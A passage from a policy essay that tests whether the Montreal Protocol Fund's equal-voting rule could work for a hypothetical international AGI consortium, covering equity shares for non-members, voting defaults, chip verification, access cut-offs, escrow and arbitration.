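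Forethought defends the American majority as necessary to secure American participation. It argues that the United States dominates AI, and that the most likely alternative to an international project is one the United States controls completely. It adds that a majority shareholder can decide quickly, while the two-thirds rule limits American power over the most important questions. A footnote in *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the note, concedes that this voting structure underrepresents most of the world's people. Forethought thinks it may still be the best feasible arrangement, if the project needs the United States and the United States would not accept less.

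This is a reason for the 52 per cent, but not for limiting countries in good standing to 10 per cent. The project could give them some of the 23 per cent it plans to sell, which would raise less money but would not reduce the American share.

The original Intelsat also gave small countries more of a say. According to Bostrom, one of its two governing chambers gave every country one vote regardless of its investment. The United States dominated at first, but other countries gained power over time. Forethought's draft has no second chamber, but it is meant to be interim, with definitive arrangements to follow within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner.

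The author presents the whole plan as unfinished and probably wrong in its details. In the newsletter footnotes, the author also reports becoming more hesitant about an international project, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems safe.

### Who judges good standing

A country that stays outside Forethought's project is "in good standing" if it meets two conditions. It must verifiably not have tried to train a model above the 10<sup>27</sup> line without permission, and it must not have launched cyberattacks or other aggression against members. In return it would receive:

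- a share of the project's equity and profits;
- the right to buy access to some of the project's models, which would run on the project's own computers;
- the right to trade in AI-related products and in goods that AI has helped to develop;
- a commitment that nobody will use the project's AI to violate its sovereignty;
- a "fair share of newly-valuable resources", which the draft does not define.

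Countries not in good standing get none of this, and members exclude them from all AI-related trade. Members keep some advantages over all non-members, including the ability to buy the most advanced chips.

The equity would be thinly spread. Half of the 10 per cent goes to countries in equal portions and half in proportion to population. If 100 countries were in good standing, one with 2 per cent of their combined population would get 0.05 per cent from the first half and 0.10 per cent from the second, or 0.15 per cent in total. If the project earned $100 billion a year and paid all of it out, that country would receive $150 million a year.

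It is unclear whether this equity carries votes. Forethought says votes come with equity and only countries can have them, which suggests that it does. But the draft treaty lists influence over decisions among the extra benefits of membership. The board of governors also includes only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment in the project, and a country that is given its equity has invested nothing. Even if all the reserved equity carried votes, its 10 per cent share could not block a decision by itself.

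Whether a country is in good standing counts as a major decision, so shareholders would decide it by a two-thirds vote. The draft provides no appeal or outside court, and it does not specify what happens if the vote fails. If countries keep their standing until two-thirds vote to remove it, a large minority of shareholders can protect them. But if countries need a two-thirds vote to obtain standing, the United States can keep any of them out, because no vote can reach two-thirds without it.

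Enforcing the project's agreements is a major decision too. If the United States used the project's AI against a non-member, despite the promise to respect non-members' sovereignty, it could use its 52 per cent of the votes to block any action against itself. The price of access to the models is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently set it alone. The project may also move the 10<sup>27</sup> line as technology changes. A non-member could therefore have to pay more for the benefits or meet stricter conditions, without having had a say in either.

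Forethought would offer benefits mainly to give outsiders less reason to steal the project's models, race against it or cut corners on safety. Fairness is a secondary aim. The main aim implies that the countries with the best prospects of building frontier AI are the most important to satisfy, but the formula for dividing the equity doesn't account for what each country gives up.

### What the other proposals ask in return

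MAGIC would restrict training outside the consortium more than Forethought's proposal would. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested prohibiting outside training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a thousandth of Forethought's figure. They chose that threshold for the models of 2023, however. Members would instruct cloud-computing companies to block larger runs. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, could continue.

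MAGIC has no equivalent of good standing. A country that wants the benefits has to sign the treaty, and members would deny non-signatories advanced chips, chip designs and the machines for making chips. Signatories that broke the rules would face the same export controls. To make this acceptable, the consortium would commit early to letting every nation join the moratorium and share the benefits, but not to giving every nation access to the laboratory. A smaller group of vetted experts would do the sensitive research.

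Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first benefits to be scientific discoveries, such as new medicines. Sharing a discovery with one more country costs little or nothing, so members would have less to fight over than the ozone Fund's recipients, who compete for the same budget. Later, general-purpose systems might produce large profits, which members would have to divide. The paper calls for an equitable mechanism for doing so but does not design one. It also promises meaningful influence over AI to countries that would otherwise be sidelined, but it proposes no voting rule. It expressly leaves political feasibility aside.

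The Oxford blueprint, by Abecassis and colleagues, is for "bridge powers", countries with good researchers and some computing capacity but too little to keep up with the frontier alone. By the blueprint's figures, the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. The blueprint proposes that bridge powers pool computers, researchers and data, and it does not call for restraint. Members would get guaranteed, cheap access to the resulting models, and licences might go to all of them equally or in proportion to what each contributed.

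The memo's only recommendation on voting is an "agile" structure that avoids lengthy consensus procedures and gives appointed managers discretion. Countries could take part at different levels, from founding member to research partner. The founders would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them.

Few poor countries could take this route. The memo projects that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that a leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. Bridge powers might be able to afford this together, but most of the ozone Fund's recipients would still buy or receive AI from someone else.

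The blueprint would also conflict with Forethought's plan. Under the blueprint, a group of bridge powers outside Forethought's project would lose their good standing if they trained a model above the line without permission. But Forethought lists the threat of a rival programme among the ways other democracies could persuade the United States to accept an international project. A country that could credibly build its own AI would have much more bargaining power.

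Bostrom proposes selling influence rather than granting it. In one version, a single company based in the United States issues three classes of shares with equal rights to profit but different numbers of votes, for example 1, 10 and 1,000 per share. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares, but the company might reserve the other two classes for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI.

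He prefers shares because courts and governments already know how to protect property, whereas a new international body would be slow to set up and untested. Shares would also give wealthy and powerful people abroad a personal stake in the project's survival. He acknowledges that people in poor countries would each have very little influence, but argues that they would have even less if the American government took over AI development. He supports this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). He estimates it at about 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's share ownership and 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and no one else.

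That comparison favours share ownership over an American monopoly, but it does not cover equal votes for groups of countries. Bostrom accepts that a project under the United Nations would be more inclusive, but objects that those who now hold power would probably not agree to it. He also concedes that the chance to buy shares is currently "certainly not enough" to make America's rivals give up their own AI programmes.

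### If the benefits stop

An ozone grant leaves the recipient with equipment in its own factory, but access to an AI model that runs on someone else's computers can end within a day. Abecassis and colleagues' main argument against relying on foreign AI is that a provider can restrict the service, degrade it or cut it off. They propose that members own the models jointly and keep the computers in member countries. They add that members with differing interests would find it harder than a single state to withhold the technology from others, because they would have to agree to do so.

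Forethought proposes safeguards against the danger for the founders. Half of the project's computing capacity would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have a switch that could shut down the data centres. The project would encrypt the models and divide the key, so that nobody could use them unless six of the nine founders agreed. The author doubts that the United States would tolerate the switches and suggests a milder version, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. Non-members would have no switch and no part of the key. If the project stopped paying or supplying them, they could protest, or start training their own models and lose any remaining benefits.

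Bostrom gives other governments more ways to respond. They could vote their shares, regulate the company's products at home, put diplomatic pressure on the United States, invoke any treaty that covered the project or, as a last resort, seize data centres on their territory. If the company had a legal duty to benefit the public, they could also sue it in American courts.

He also describes a shared off switch that no country could use alone. Suppose nine countries each regularly send the data centres a coded message, and the centres keep running as long as at least four messages arrive. The centres would then stop only if at least six countries withheld their messages.

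Most of these remedies protect investors better than they protect users. The United States could ban exports of the most capable systems for security reasons while foreign shareholders continued to collect dividends. The stronger remedies also require a country to own shares, host a data centre or hold a key, and a poor country might do none of these.

Finke identifies a further weakness in any such promise. If nobody can physically stop a great power from breaking an agreement, the main deterrent is damage to its reputation. A good reputation is worth more to states with advanced AI if they still gain from trading with states that lack it, and Finke is unsure they will. A consortium might therefore keep its promises to non-members only while it needs their chips, minerals or markets, and AI could reduce that need.

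### Benefits as a reason to sign

Other work on AI treaties also treats benefits mainly as an inducement to join. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) suggests that sharing AI resources and technology could attract states not at the forefront. It cites an argument by Claire Dennis, who co-wrote MAGIC, and others that sharing may also suit the leading states by giving them a larger market. It acknowledges that benefit-sharing matters for other reasons too.

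They combine this with a threat of trade restrictions, using a scheme from Robert Trager and others. An international organisation would certify that countries meet common AI standards, and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. If the United States and China took part, staying out would be costly for most other governments. The Montreal Protocol's limits on trade with non-members had a similar purpose.

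*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a review of international security agreements, found that such agreements often offer states clear benefits for joining or remaining, and that many international bodies have no direct enforcement powers. Withholding those benefits may then be an organisation's main way to penalise a member that breaks the rules, but this arrangement does not protect a member that has followed the rules from losing the benefits too.

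*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) pays more attention to giving developing countries a voice. It calls for diverse participation in setting the agenda, rules and technical standards for AI, citing the UN climate convention and World Trade Organization negotiations as models. Separately, it recommends training, shared knowledge and resources for developing countries, citing programmes of the World Health Organization and the World Trade Organization. Under such an arrangement, a country could participate fully in writing AI standards but have no vote on how much help it received.

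### What these authors take from the Montreal Protocol

Hausenloy and colleagues cite the ozone treaty as a precedent for MAGIC because governments facing a global danger agreed to phase out CFCs and moved to safer HFCs. They compare this with the switch to unleaded petrol, where restrictions on leaded petrol helped a cleaner fuel that had at first been less competitive. They hope a ban on today's AI methods would similarly give researchers time to develop AI that is safe by design.

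The history of CFCs partly supports them, since the prospect of controls revived research on substitutes. But chemists in the 1980s already knew of candidate substances, whereas Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little empirical evidence for safer kinds of AI. HFCs, which were among the substitutes for CFCs, also turned out to need controls. The paper's precedent for developing countries' access to technology is a trade agreement on patents and medicines, not the Fund.

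*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) comes closer to discussing the Fund. It attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to scientific consensus, available alternatives and economic arrangements that dealt with the unequal burden. It notes that financial assistance and technology transfer made cooperation attractive to developing countries, but does not credit the recipients' votes. It suggests that similar arrangements could reassure countries that fear losing out from AI safety measures, but warns that AI moves faster than the ozone problem did, involves more kinds of actors and affects competition more immediately.

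Governments signed the Vienna Convention in 1985, which committed them to studying the ozone problem, and agreed on binding limits in Montreal two years later. Finke thinks this sequence would be too slow for AI, because ozone loss was slow and roughly linear while AI progress is fast and exponential. Finke therefore proposes that an AI agreement start with limits on training, and that an expert organisation spend up to five years working out when governments could safely relax them.

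The ozone treaty lets members withdraw, but none ever has. Finke would let a signatory to an AI agreement leave at four months' notice, mainly in case a country outside it acquired enough chips to catch up. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would drop the withdrawal clause. Members would therefore have reason to pay non-members for restraint even if none of them ever built a dangerous system, because that restraint would remove the members' main reason for leaving.

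## Testing the Fund's voting rule on an AGI consortium

No AGI consortium exists, so any test of the Fund's voting rule must use a hypothetical one. Forethought's plan is detailed enough for this because it specifies who holds the shares, what non-members receive and which decisions need two-thirds of the votes.

### A hypothetical benefits committee

Suppose the project sets up a benefits committee with fourteen seats, seven for consortium members and seven for non-members in good standing. Each group picks its own representatives. Under the Fund's rule, any five states can block a proposal, and so can any four from the same group. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shareholders' votes but only one of the fourteen on this committee, so it would need three other consortium members to vote with it to block a proposal through its own group.

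The table shows who gains from a deadlock under two possible defaults.

| Decision | If a failed vote leaves things as they are | If a failed vote stops things |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the benefit pool | The old amount continues. Four non-members can prevent a cut. | Payments end. Four members can end them. |
| Eligibility rules | The old rules stay. Four non-members can prevent stricter ones. | Nobody qualifies until the groups agree. Four members can withhold all benefits. |
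| Suspending a non-member | The country keeps its benefits. Four non-members can protect it. | The country loses its benefits until the committee clears it. Four members can keep it out. |
| Starting a training run | The run goes ahead. Four members can protect it. | There is no run. Four non-members can prevent it. |

Suppose the project earns $100 billion a year and pays all of it out, so that the 10 per cent of equity reserved for non-members yields $10 billion. The members want to cut this to $6 billion. If the current amount continues until the committee changes it, four non-members can vote no and keep the $10 billion. If the pool expires every three years, four members can refuse to renew it at $10 billion, and the non-members must choose between $6 billion and nothing. The seats and votes are the same in both cases, but the change in default costs the non-members $4 billion a year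 if they accept the lower amount.

Even a pool that continues by default could shrink. Forethought's list of major decisions does not include how much profit to pay out, so the United States could apparently decide that alone. If the project kept $80 billion for its next training run, the reserved shares would yield only $2 billion, without the benefits committee ever voting on the cut. The United States would be strongly tempted to do this, because Forethought wants the project to fund runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade on current trends. The non-members' shares might gain value, but governments that needed the income would have to wait.

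The eligibility rules would soon be out of date, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the slowest of these rates, a model that needs 10<sup>27</sup> operations today, the most Forethought would allow without permission, would need about a ninth of that in two years, and a country could train it without breaking the rule. Members would want to lower the limit, but four non-members could block the change. Recipients under the ozone treaty have the same advantage when the parties vote on deadlines, but here a failed vote could let someone build the kind of system the agreement was meant to prevent. If the limit instead fell by two-thirds every year unless the committee voted to hold it, four members could block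 that vote and the limit would keep falling.

Suppose satellite images suggest that a non-member has built a secret data centre. If it keeps its benefits until the committee suspends it, four non-members can protect it by voting against suspension. If the accused country holds a seat, making it stand aside would hardly help, because it needs three allies to block suspension either way. With its own vote, they form a veto, and without it, only six non-members vote, so three can still prevent a majority. If benefits instead stop at the accusation, four members can cut off any country by refusing to clear it.

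Members want to carry out training runs, and non-members may want to stop them. Forethought does not list training runs among the major decisions, so under its plan the United States could start one alone. If runs went ahead by default, giving the benefits committee a vote to stop them would mean little, because four members could block any attempt. If every run needed the committee's approval, four non-members could halt the project. The United States would be unlikely to join on those terms, so a realistic benefits committee would have no vote on training.

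These votes would matter little if the members could abolish the committee, and the nine founders together hold enough votes to amend Forethought's treaty. The ozone Committee is better protected because it works under the authority of all the Montreal Protocol's parties, as the campaign group EIA (2025) describes, and most of those parties are recipients. A benefits committee would need a clause requiring the consent of most non-members for any change to its powers.

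### Who would fill the non-members' seats

Choosing their own representatives would protect non-members of the consortium less than it protects recipient countries in the Multilateral Fund. The shareholders judge whether a country is in good standing. If only countries in good standing could sit on the benefits committee, the shareholders could remove a persistent critic by questioning its standing.

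When all the members agree, they need only four of the seven non-member votes to reach the required majority. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes how a state with advanced AI could pressure a poorer government that has come to rely on that AI for public services, by threatening to withdraw it unless the government adopts some policy. Members could make the same threat to influence a committee vote. Ozone donors could also pressure recipients through aid and trade, but the Fund's grants did not give donors a service they could switch off.

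Some safeguards are simple. Non-members could elect their representatives by secret ballot, with seats for each region, and a country under investigation could keep its seat until the end of the year. Differences among the non-members would be harder to deal with. If China stayed outside the consortium but kept to the training limit, its restraint might be worth more to the members than that of all other non-members combined, yet it would have at most one vote. A government in that position would probably negotiate directly with Washington, as India bargained over its CFC plants, and leave the committee to countries with less to offer.

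### Members would build what they ask others to forgo

Ozone donors had to give up CFCs long before recipients did, so they were asking others to follow their example. A consortium would build AGI while asking other countries not to. Forethought's plan would also restrict the consortium's members, by banning them from frontier training outside the joint project, but they would own most of what the project produced. Dennis and colleagues cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a warning. States without nuclear weapons accepted its restrictions to make the world safer, but the lasting inequality between them and the nuclear powers has become more contentious over time. Equal votes on benefits might make it easier for a government to defend the AGI bargain at home, though the inequality between consortium members and other countries would remain.

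The ozone treaty is a closer model for an agreement that limits everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher and colleagues propose that a coalition of states stop training above a threshold and restrict research that would undermine the ban. The coalition would begin by putting pressure on states that stay outside, through export controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment, diplomacy and economic sanctions. Such pressure is the main alternative to paying states for restraint. If denying chips to outsiders were enough to restrain them, members would have less reason to pay them and even less reason to give them votes.

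In 1990, India and China could have undone much of what the donors achieved by making more refrigerators with CFCs. Few countries outside an AGI consortium could undermine its work in a similar way. Finke assumes that states outside an agreement would have much less ability to build frontier AI than its signatories, though not a negligible one. A government without a large data centre gives up little by promising not to train a frontier model, and members would have little reason to pay much for that promise.

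Such countries could still cause trouble by hosting other people's chips. Barnett warns that enough untracked hardware in states that refuse to cooperate could make tracking unworkable, and that researchers might move to places that are hard to monitor. These countries' leverage would also grow. If a dangerous training run needs 100,000 chips today and that number falls by two-thirds each year, a run of the same length would need about 11,000 chips in two years and 1,200 in four. Members might therefore want these countries' cooperation before they can demand more for it.

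### What inspectors could check

The ozone Fund can tie payments to results because, as UNEP explains, it has verifiable figures for production and consumption. With AI, inspectors would have to measure a proxy for the danger. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), say that a direct ban on dangerous development would not be workable because the dangers are too poorly understood. They propose checking instead that chips are not being used for large training runs.

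New chips would be the easiest to monitor. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that one company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, another manufactures almost all of those chips, and three make the special memory they use. Inspectors could watch a few factories, much as the parties to the Montreal Protocol could concentrate on the few countries that made CFCs.

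Chips already sold are harder to find. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest could also be traced, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A site with the computing power of 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. One program that examines satellite images found every data centre above that size in its sample but missed all four below it, and a site with a hundred H100s fits in a shipping container.

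If a government hides a site, even 100,000 H100s might escape notice. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. If the figure is right, a run that needs 100,000 chips today could fit into a barely visible site within about two years, even on the slowest estimate of progress.

Inspectors inside a data centre could do more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, suggests cameras, suppliers' records and a method borrowed from nuclear inspections, in which inspectors compare a building with its plans to check for hidden rooms. These checks work less well if a developer spreads training over many small sites. If thousands of ordinary consumer devices could do the training together, checks that focus on AI chips would miss it.

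A country that broke the rules would also struggle to prove that it had stopped. A recipient that exceeds its ozone limit can import less the following year and be back in compliance, as Saint Vincent was in 2025. But a trained model can be copied, and the files of the largest openly available ones take up only about a terabyte. Barnett thinks a state might be unable to prove that it had deleted every copy. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but only a few can run it. Forethought's test of whether a country has ever tried to train above the line without permission would therefore be hard to pass again after a breach, and a country that cannot return to compliance has little reason to cooperate.

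The committee could instead pay countries for registering their chips and admitting inspectors, since outsiders can confirm both. It would still have no equivalent of the stations that detected CFC-11 in the air when it was missing from factory records.

Non-members would have their own reasons to want inspections, for example to check that members kept their promise to respect non-members' sovereignty. But governments may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres and secret research programmes, which members are the most likely to have. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open who would run an inspection system and settle disputes. If the shareholders appointed the inspectors, non-members would have little reason to trust a report that cleared the members.

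### Access that can end in an evening

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the American AI company Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and disabled both models for every customer, including Americans. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and reports that a US official confirmed it came from the Commerce Department.

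Equal votes on a benefits committee would have made no difference that evening. The order came from the company's government, not its board. Under Forethought's plan, half of the project's computers would be in the United States. A committee could block a decision by the project to withdraw a service, but it could not overrule an American export order.

Commercial interests offer some protection. The Straits Times' *AI has granted America vast new powers*, an opinion article from that month, said the ban was unlikely to last and cited Anthropic's figure that 80 per cent of its consumer use is outside the United States. It also warned that such orders could push other countries towards China. These are reasons for a government to use its power sparingly, but a non-member could not rely on them during a crisis.

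Cash and models that a country can download and run itself are the benefits most like an ozone grant already spent on equipment, because they can't be withdrawn. Dennis and colleagues point out that governments can spend cash on any need, whether or not it involves AI. But nobody could recall a downloaded model that turned out to be dangerous, so members would be most reluctant to share their most capable models this way. Cash is therefore the better benefit for a country that fears being cut off.

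### Speed and secrecy

Dennis and colleagues warn that UN processes are often too slow for AI. A benefits committee as slow as the ozone Committee in its HFC talks could not respond in time to a stolen model or a secret training run, but slowness matters less for payments. If benefits continue by default, non-members lose little while the committee argues, and members have more reason to hurry.

Secrecy would cause trouble whatever the outcome of the vote. The evidence against a non-member might come from spies or satellites whose abilities the members want to hide. The members could either ask the other non-members to suspend a country without seeing the evidence, or show it to governments that might pass it on. Ozone inspectors rarely have this problem, because the records they check, such as coolant invoices, are seldom secret. A small panel of experts with security clearance could examine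 the evidence and report only whether it was convincing. Non-members would have more reason to believe the report if they had chosen half of the panel.

### The case for equal votes

Non-members have good reason to doubt promises about money. The UN has long asked rich countries to give 0.7 per cent of their national income in aid, but only five of 31 exceeded that in 2023. Dennis and colleagues expect countries to be just as sceptical about promises to share the benefits of AI. If votes were equal and payments continued by default, a member that wanted to pay less would have to persuade four non-members or break the rules openly.

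AI could also make it harder for the most powerful states to bind themselves. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A penalty that would deter a government today may look trivial once AI has made its country far richer and stronger, and a later government may have different aims. A country strong enough to break a promise can also ignore a committee, but this is a bigger problem in the later years than in the early ones, when members would still need other countries' chips, customers and cooperation.

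Equal votes might also bring more countries into the consortium. According to a UN count cited by Dennis and colleagues, 118 countries belonged to none of the major non-UN international AI agreements sampled. Governments that have a say in the rules may be more willing to admit inspectors and register their chips. The ozone treaty is only modest evidence for this, since money probably did more than votes to bring in India and China.

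### The case against

Safety is the strongest objection if the committee controls eligibility. Four non-members could keep an outdated training limit or protect a country that was secretly building a dangerous model. Deadlock in the ozone treaty could prolong ozone damage, but governments could still correct the policy later. They might not be able to undo the release of a dangerous model. The simplest answer is to let the committee decide only what happens to a country's benefits, not the training limit. Non-members would then have to accept limits that others could tighten without their consent, which is what India and China disliked about the ozone treaty's original voting rule.

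The founders might also walk away. Forethought thinks the United States would be easier to persuade to join because it would still control "the vast majority of what happens". Losing control of who is in good standing would make the offer less attractive. But equal votes over a tenth of the profits would be a much smaller concession than that, and the United States accepted equal votes on the ozone Committee while paying up to a quarter of the Fund's budget. That precedent is encouraging but limited, because the ozone money was small and had little military importance.

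Another objection is that non-members would vote on the less important question. Countries that receive money from the Fund have a say over the chemicals as well as the grants. Non-members on a benefits committee would only help divide the profits, while shareholders decided what to build and when to release it. If the project lost control of its AI, a country would suffer whether or not it had received its share. The founders might even cite its seat on the committee to claim that the world had agreed to the risk.

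Defenders could answer that some influence is better than none, and that non-members might later bargain for more, starting with a veto over any change to the sovereignty promise. Members that meant to keep the promise would lose little by agreeing. But without a power like this over the technology, equal seats would give non-members much less than ozone recipients got in 1990.

### Four ways to adjust the rule

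A consortium could limit equal voting or support it with other guarantees.

| Design | What it gives non-members | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes on benefits only | A veto over rules for dividing the money | Shareholders keep the profits in the project |
| Automatic payment | Money without a vote | Members stop paying |
| Escrow | Money from a third party if members stop paying | The deposit is too small, or members seize it |
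| Outside arbitration | An independent ruling on their standing | Members ignore the ruling |

If the equal votes covered only benefits, shareholders would keep control of training and release, and the committee would decide how to divide the pool, whether to pay in cash or AI services, and what counts as proof of good standing. The founders would probably accept this version most easily. It would work only if shareholders could not empty the pool through decisions made outside the committee, as in the case where they kept $80 billion for a training run.

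Automatic payment would address that weakness if the formula used revenue instead of profit. Suppose the project takes in $300 billion a year and makes a profit of $100 billion. A levy of 3.3 per cent on revenue would raise about $10 billion, and the amount would not fall if the project spent its profit on more chips. Dennis and colleagues discuss a related idea, the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies promise to donate part of any extraordinary profits, a promise that is easier to make before the money exists. But a formula alone could not force anyone to pay, as with the ozone Fund's assessed shares.

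In escrow, an independent third party holds money or other assets and releases them when certain conditions are met. Patell and Guest propose it as a way for the United States to reassure its rivals, and identify three difficulties that would also apply to benefits. If members got the deposit back on a fixed date, they could wait until then and break their promise afterward. The right amount is hard to set, because losing a sum that would hurt a country today may not matter to it once it has powerful AI. Such a country might also take the deposit back by force.

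The first difficulty has a fairly simple answer for regular payments. Members could keep two years of benefits on deposit, $20 billion in the example, and top up the deposit every year. They would not get the money back while the agreement lasted, and if they stopped paying, the third party would go on paying non-members for two years. That might be long enough to negotiate or find another supplier.

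Patell and Guest also suggest placing AI chips in a country over which the United States has little control. Americans could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its commitment. For a consortium, destroying the chips would be safer, because a host that seized them could use them for the training it had promised not to do.

Arbitration would help most with suspensions, where equal votes let either group protect its friends or punish its opponents. A panel of arbitrators, rather than four members or four non-members, could decide within, say, 60 days whether a country had broken the rules. The country would keep its cash benefits in the meantime, but the members could pause its access to dangerous AI services at once, because waiting 60 days might be too risky. The arbitrators could not force a powerful state to comply, but if they could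 order the escrow holder to release the deposit, non-members would be paid without the losing government's cooperation.

These designs work better together than separately. A levy would fill the pool, the deposit would cover a missed payment, and arbitrators would decide who had lost the right to benefits. Equal votes would still help in dividing the money and appointing the arbitrators, inspectors and escrow holder, since neither group would trust people chosen by the other. Even this combination would protect money much better than access to the AI. A non-member whose hospitals relied on the project's AI could receive its full share of the deposit and still lose the service.
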